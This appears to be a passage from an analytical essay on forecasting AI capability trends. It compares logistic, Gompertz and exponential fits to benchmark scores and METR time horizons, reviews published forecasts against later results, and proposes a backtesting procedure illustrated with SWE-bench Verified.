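Marcus's example has the first problem. GPT-4's score was already about 90% of the way from MMLU's floor to its ceiling. At the earlier speed, scores would have risen only about five points in the next 13 months. GPT-4 Turbo may have gained less than that, but the slowdown didn't last. GPQA Diamond scores rose steeply over the following year.

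### Evidence that would separate the two readings

A harder test separates the two readings much better than the one whose curve has flattened. Suppose a second benchmark measures the same skill but is four units harder than the one in the table. All three versions start at 2% on the harder benchmark. After four years, steady growth gives 50% on the harder benchmark and 98% on the old one, slowing growth gives 11% and 87%, and accelerating growth gives 95% and 99.9%.

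Combining many benchmarks reduces the dependence on any one of them. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150 on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Mantell and Stewart report that Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October 2026 and that two other models scored higher. That is a rise of at least 14 points a year, compared with the roughly 13 that Ho and colleagues' estimate for 2023 to 2025 implies. These scores show no sign of a slowdown, although the index itself assumes logistic curves.

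*Large language models are not improving exponentially* also makes a better argument for slowing, which is that a steady rise in scores could hide slower progress in the models themselves if developers have to spend many times more for each gain. On a benchmark of pencil puzzles, the leading model, GPT-5.4, cost $8.08 per attempt and GPT-5.2 cost $5.07, while the lower-scoring GPT-5.1 cost $0.28. Running each new model at the same cost per item would show how much of the rise remains.

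Results from real work could also differ from those of every benchmark. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues drew on METR's tests of public models to conclude, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure. At about the same time, Naam argued in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks favour tidy tasks that a program can mark. He cited OpenAI's internal data, in which the length of research tasks that AI completes with 80% success grew much more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart predict.

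Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat progress on benchmarks as progress on real work. But growth can fall short of a forecast without slowing down, and four months of data from one company can't establish a slowdown. A longer series on the same kinds of tasks could, especially if it began before the benchmarks flattened.

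## Extrapolating an unfinished curve

Forecasters usually have only the first part of a benchmark's score history and want to know when later scores will be reached. A curve that fits the early scores very closely can still be badly wrong about the later ones.

### What early scores determine

In the logistic equation, the term that slows growth has almost no effect while scores are low. As Sandberg and colleagues point out, early data therefore determine the growth rate fairly well but contain little information about the midpoint or the *asymptote*, the level at which the curve flattens. Late data determine the asymptote but not the early growth rate.

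Both logistic curves below have a floor of 0%. The first has a ceiling of 50%, a rate of 2.2 per year and a midpoint after 2.53 years. The second has a ceiling of 100%, a rate of 2.0 per year and a midpoint after three years.

| Year | Curve ending at 50% | Curve ending at 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.7% | 1.8% |
| 1.5 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 11.9% |
| 2.5 | 24.2% | 26.9% |
| 3 | 36.9% | 50.0% |
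| 4 | 48.1% | 88.1% |
| 5 | 49.8% | 98.2% |

The curves stay within 0.3 points of each other up to a score of 15%. A benchmark would need roughly 50,000 questions for two standard errors of a single score to be that small.

The errors also tend to go in one direction, with the midpoint too early and the ceiling too low. When Sandberg and colleagues fitted logistic curves to a simulated epidemic at successive dates, each fitted midpoint fell close to the date of the forecast until the real midpoint arrived. Fitted asymptotes tend towards about twice the latest value, and the researchers recommend treating them as lower bounds. (If growth starts to slow very early, the estimate can be too high.) They cite failed forecasts of peak oil and COVID-19 case numbers as examples of the problem.

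Some processes grow exponentially until they are halfway to their limit and only then start to slow. Before the halfway point, the curve doesn't depend on the limit, so even perfect measurements couldn't show where the limit is.

### What a known ceiling leaves open

A benchmark's ceiling is roughly known in advance, unlike that of an epidemic or an oil field, and this settles the choice between the two curves in the table. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb from epidemic forecasting that predictions become reliable once the curve has passed a third of its final level, but they would trust it only if that level comes from independent evidence.

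Even then, the date can remain very uncertain. Suppose the best score on a 200-item benchmark goes from 5% to 15% in six months, with a floor of 0% and a ceiling of 100%. Each of the three S-curves fits both scores exactly, but they disagree about how long it will take to get from 15% to 90%:

- Logistic: 1.6 years
- Cumulative normal: 1.9 years
- Gompertz: 3.2 years

Sampling error matters even more. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the logistic forecast has a 95% range of about one to four years. All of these figures depend on the assumption that capability keeps growing at the same pace.

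### Backtesting forecasts

In a *backtest*, researchers forecast the later part of a history using only the earlier part, then measure the error. Pimpale and colleagues did this with 38 models and six benchmarks, including MMLU-Pro, GPQA and the hardest problems in MATH. They ordered the models by release date and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They used an expanding window, fitting their curves to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. They counted only models that were at the frontier towards the error.

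Predicting scores directly from release dates gave a typical error of 0.125, or 12.5 percentage points. Two-step methods, which use a straight line to predict general capability from the date and then a logistic curve to predict the score from capability, did better. Their error was 0.082 when the capability measure was the main component of the models' scores across benchmarks, and 0.095 when it was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two models' responses and choose the better one.

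The second curve is fitted to more data because it includes weaker models, but the extra step doesn't always help. When Pimpale and colleagues forecast from training compute instead of dates, going through Elo raised the error from 0.119 to 0.197. The comparisons are noisy because few models were at the frontier, and some test windows covered only two months, so the backtests provide little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts a year ahead.

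### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three agent benchmarks for January 2026, predicting Elo from the date and then the score from Elo. The newest model in their data was o1, from December 2024. For SWE-bench Verified and Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, they made one forecast for their own simple harness and another that included the best public results.

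Pimpale and colleagues forecast a score of 87% on SWE-bench Verified with the best public harnesses. The best reported score around the target date was 80.9%, so the forecast was six points too high. They forecast 54% with a simple harness, but Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, scored 76.4% in Vals AI's minimal harness. The two harnesses differ, since Pimpale and colleagues limited each run to 50 messages and two million tokens. Even if those limits would have lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by ten points, the forecast was 12 points too low.

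The large gap they expected between simple and elaborate harnesses had therefore mostly closed. They had warned that their method didn't account for reasoning models, which may explain much of the error. Their forecast dates for a score of 90% were March 2026 with the best harness, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027, and January 2028 with the simple one. Claude Opus 5 had reached 97.0% in the minimal harness by September 2026, at least 15 months before the second date. (Memorised fixes may have helped it.)

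The Cybench forecasts were 66% and 55%. Checking them fairly requires the score of a frontier model from around January 2026, run in the same simple harness, and a public leaderboard result from the same month. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a score near 60% has a standard error of almost eight points, and one result could easily be consistent with both forecasts. The simple-harness forecast was a long extrapolation, because the highest score it was based on was 20%, or eight tasks.

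For RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, the forecast was 0.73 on a scale where 1 is the expert baseline. The closest available evidence is the share of runs that passed a threshold based on human performance, listed in a post on modelling assumptions by METR (2026). Claude Opus 4.5 passed an average of 40% of its runs across five tasks. A pass rate can't be converted into an average score, so this result is neither clearly above nor clearly below the forecast. On the four tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 didn't always pass, Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, passed between 86% and 100% of its runs. That makes the forecast of December 2026 for reaching a score of 1 look late, although the threshold for passing may be lower than a score of 1. The 95% interval for that date ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so almost any outcome would have been consistent with it.

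### SWE-bench curves that levelled off below 80%

In late 2025, one analyst fitted logistic and cumulative normal curves with free ceilings to four SWE-bench rankings. All the curves levelled off below 80%. The analyst considered an error rate above 20% implausible and concluded that progress was probably slowing.

The scores soon passed those asymptotes. In the minimal harness, they rose 2.3 logits in less than a year, which is also evidence against a lasting slowdown. More likely, a curve fitted with a free ceiling puts that ceiling too low when recent scores are close together, as happened with one fit on GPQA Diamond.

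### A sigmoid fitted to METR's time horizons

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, a February 2026 preprint by Ge, Bastani and Bastani, fits a logistic curve to METR's time horizons, the task lengths at which models succeed half the time. Unlike a percentage, a time horizon has no upper limit, so forecasters must estimate the curve's ceiling from the data alone. They lose the main advantage of benchmark scores, which is a known maximum.

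Ge and colleagues fitted the horizons of 15 record-setting models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, against their release dates. The fitted curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, eight months before the preprint. They concluded that a plateau was plausible, but thought continued exponential growth was too, and presented their work as a demonstration of how fragile such forecasts are.

The height of the plateau follows roughly from the date of the midpoint. A logistic curve with a floor of zero ends at twice its midpoint value, and METR's estimates at the time were 94 minutes for o3 (April 2025) and 109 minutes for Grok 4 (July 2025). The fitted ceiling was therefore around 200 minutes.

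The curve fitted the existing data well, with a mean squared error of 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential. But Ge and colleagues minimised errors in minutes, whereas METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon. Measuring both fits in minutes therefore favours their curve, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. Fitting in minutes also gives most of the weight to the few latest models, because a 20% error is 35 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and about one minute for GPT-4.

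A logistic curve also implies that the doubling time keeps lengthening. By the midpoint, the relative growth rate should have fallen to half its initial value. In its January update to the time horizons, METR (2026) found that the doubling time had shortened instead. On its original tasks, the doubling time was 165 days for models released since 2023 and 109 days for those released since 2024. On an enlarged set of tasks, the figures were 131 and 89 days.

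### Testing the fit against later models

Claude Opus 4.5 is the first test of a plateau at 200 minutes. METR added it to its chart on 19 December 2025, but the preprint's data end with a model from November. Its estimated horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes, well above 200 minutes, but METR's (2026) note on the measure's limitations gives a 95% interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. That result alone doesn't rule out the plateau.

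Claude Opus 4.6 is a stronger test of the fitted ceiling of 200 minutes. METR estimated its time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval that Understanding AI reports as 5 to 66 hours. Comparing that estimate directly with 200 minutes would be unfair, because METR measured it on the enlarged set of tasks, which had raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. It is safer to compare each figure with GPT-5's horizon on the same tasks. The ceiling was about 1.45 times GPT-5's horizon on the old tasks. On the new tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's horizon was 1.5 times GPT-5's, about level with the ceiling, but Claude Opus 4.6's was 3.4 times GPT-5's.

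Taking the ratio of two models' horizons also removes some of the uncertainty, because Kwa and colleagues find that errors in the horizons are highly correlated between models. An unusually easy set of tasks, for example, raises them all. Other choices in the analysis reduce Claude Opus 4.6's lead over GPT-5 but don't eliminate it. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowers Claude Opus 4.6's horizon to 7 hours 11 minutes, still twice GPT-5's. Fitting other reasonable curves for success against task length lowers it by up to 35%, which still leaves it about 2.2 times GPT-5's.

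In May 2026, METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's time horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, but even 8 hours would be far above the fitted plateau of about 200 minutes, so that ceiling was wrong.

That doesn't prove that growth is exponential. METR rejects a logistic fit partly because small differences in early data can produce very different asymptotes, a reason close to the preprint's point about fragility.

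A second model in the preprint multiplies two S-curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its reasoning. It puts the fastest improvement in basic ability in November 2024 and the fastest improvement in reasoning in June 2026. The forecast stays close to METR's exponential until about July 2026 and then flattens, so none of the results above can test it.

Later evidence gives it little support so far. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, describes a November update with much longer tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that require judgment. METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) covers a separate METR study of Anthropic's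 internal data. On Anthropic's own index, its models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR cautions that the index covers easily checked tasks and may exaggerate the real improvement. Anthropic also removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, so outsiders can't verify the result.

A measure without an upper limit can still have an uneven scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) re-analysed METR's 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI systems than 2-minute tasks. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that the horizons have grown exponentially. But even if capability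 grew steadily, the curve could bend because of how difficulty varies with task length.

### Scott Alexander's reply

In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander replies to people who dismiss AI forecasts because "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids". He accepts the slogan but objects that it gives no information about when a curve will bend. His main example is the June 2025 inflection. His others are United Nations birth-rate projections and official solar power forecasts, in which forecasters repeatedly expected a trend to level off soon when it didn't.

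Alexander argues that people who predict a plateau should explain what will cause it. If they treat AI progress as a mystery, their default should be Lindy's Law, the rule that a trend will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. He dates the current era of AI to 2019, so he expects about seven more years, with a 22% chance that the trend ends within two. The 22% follows from assuming that a trend of age $a$ ends within the next $x$ years with probability

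$$1 - \frac{a}{a+x} = 1 - \frac{7}{9} = 22\%.$$

The result depends heavily on the starting date. If the relevant trend is the faster growth since 2024, it is about two years old and the chance is 50%. If it began in 2017, the year Alexander gives for GPT-1, the chance is 18%. Sandberg and colleagues advise caution with this kind of reasoning even when the starting date is known. The examples are also selective, since they are all cases in which forecasters expected a slowdown too soon. Exponentials that people extrapolated for too long would support the opposite conclusion.

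His main objection still holds. Growth must end eventually, but that is not evidence that it is ending now. The objection applies best to measures without an upper limit, such as the time horizon. Scores on a percentage benchmark have to flatten as they near 100%, so only the date is uncertain.

### A procedure for forecasting

1. Fix the floor and ceiling from evidence outside the fit, such as an audit. If the ceiling is uncertain, use both ends of its range.
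2. Check that the scores have left the floor. If the differences between them are no larger than their standard errors, there is no rate to extrapolate, and the right answer is to give no date.
3. Fit several families of curves to the record-setting scores.
4. Hide the latest records, refit the curves and measure the error. The hidden period should be as long as the forecast, if the history allows it.
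5. Give a range of dates that covers all the fits and allows for the error in the backtest. Kwa and colleagues, for example, extrapolated their trend to a time horizon of one working month and gave a range from mid-2028 to mid-2031.

### The procedure applied to SWE-bench Verified

We can test the procedure on a forecast whose outcome is known, using the scores that Pimpale and colleagues collected in their simple harness. A forecaster in December 2024 might have wanted to know when the frontier score would reach 75%.

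| Model | Score | Date in their data | Date of the version tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 2.1 | 3.8% | November 2023 | November 2023 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.0% | March 2022 | January 2024 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 14.8% | February 2024 | February 2024 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 17.1% | November 2023 | April 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 26.9% | June 2024 | June 2024 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (update) | 33.1% | October 2024 | October 2024 |
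| o1 | 34.2% | December 2024 | December 2024 |

The dates for two models are those of earlier versions, which changes the number of records. All seven models set records with the dates in the last column, but with those in the third column, Claude 2.1 and Claude 3 Opus never held the record, which leaves five points.

A system can't pass a task by guessing, so the floor is 0%. The ceiling could be anywhere from 90% to 100%. The lower figure is based on Brand and Denain's estimate that 5% to 10% of the tasks are invalid, which was published six months after this imaginary forecast.

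In January 2024, the forecaster would have had only the scores of 3.8% and 5.0%. The gap between them is 1.2 points, with a standard error of 1.3, so the procedure would not have given a date. By December 2024, the scores were well above the floor.

**Fits.** The table gives the forecast for the start of January 2026 and the date at which each curve reaches 75%.

| Curve | Ceiling | January 2026, dates in their data | 75% reached | January 2026, dates of tested versions | 75% reached |
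|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 100% | 56% | December 2026 | 80% | November 2025 |
| Logistic | 90% | 55% | April 2027 | 75% | January 2026 |
| Cumulative normal | 100% | 54% | March 2027 | 78% | November 2025 |
| Gompertz | 100% | 50% | Early 2028 | 70% | April 2026 |

Correcting two dates changes the forecast by about 20 points or more in every row, more than changing the curve or the ceiling does. The original dates may also have lowered Pimpale and colleagues' own forecast of 54%, because it started from release date.

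The backtest fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% to the records up to June 2024 and uses it to forecast the last two records, which were 33% and 34%. The forecasts are 33% and 36% with the original dates, and 56% and 69% with the corrected dates. The original dates also give a much closer fit to the full history, with a typical error of 0.8 points instead of 5.0.

The wrong dates do better on both checks. They place two scores too early, which happens to put the logits almost on a straight line, and a backtest can't detect an error in its own data. The corrected dates give better forecasts of the actual result, 76.4% in a similar harness, but their poor backtest shows that this was partly luck.

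**Range.** With the corrected dates, adding the last two records halves the fitted rate from 3.5 to 1.8 per year, so it is reasonable to allow for another error of a factor of two in either direction. The logistic curve with a ceiling of 100% then reaches 75% between May 2025 and October 2026, and the Gompertz curve at half its fitted rate extends the range to July 2027. Claude Opus 4.5 passed 75% in November 2025, within the range. The original dates produced an excellent fit and backtest, but they would have given a narrower range, from December 2026 to early 2028, which starts more than a year too late.
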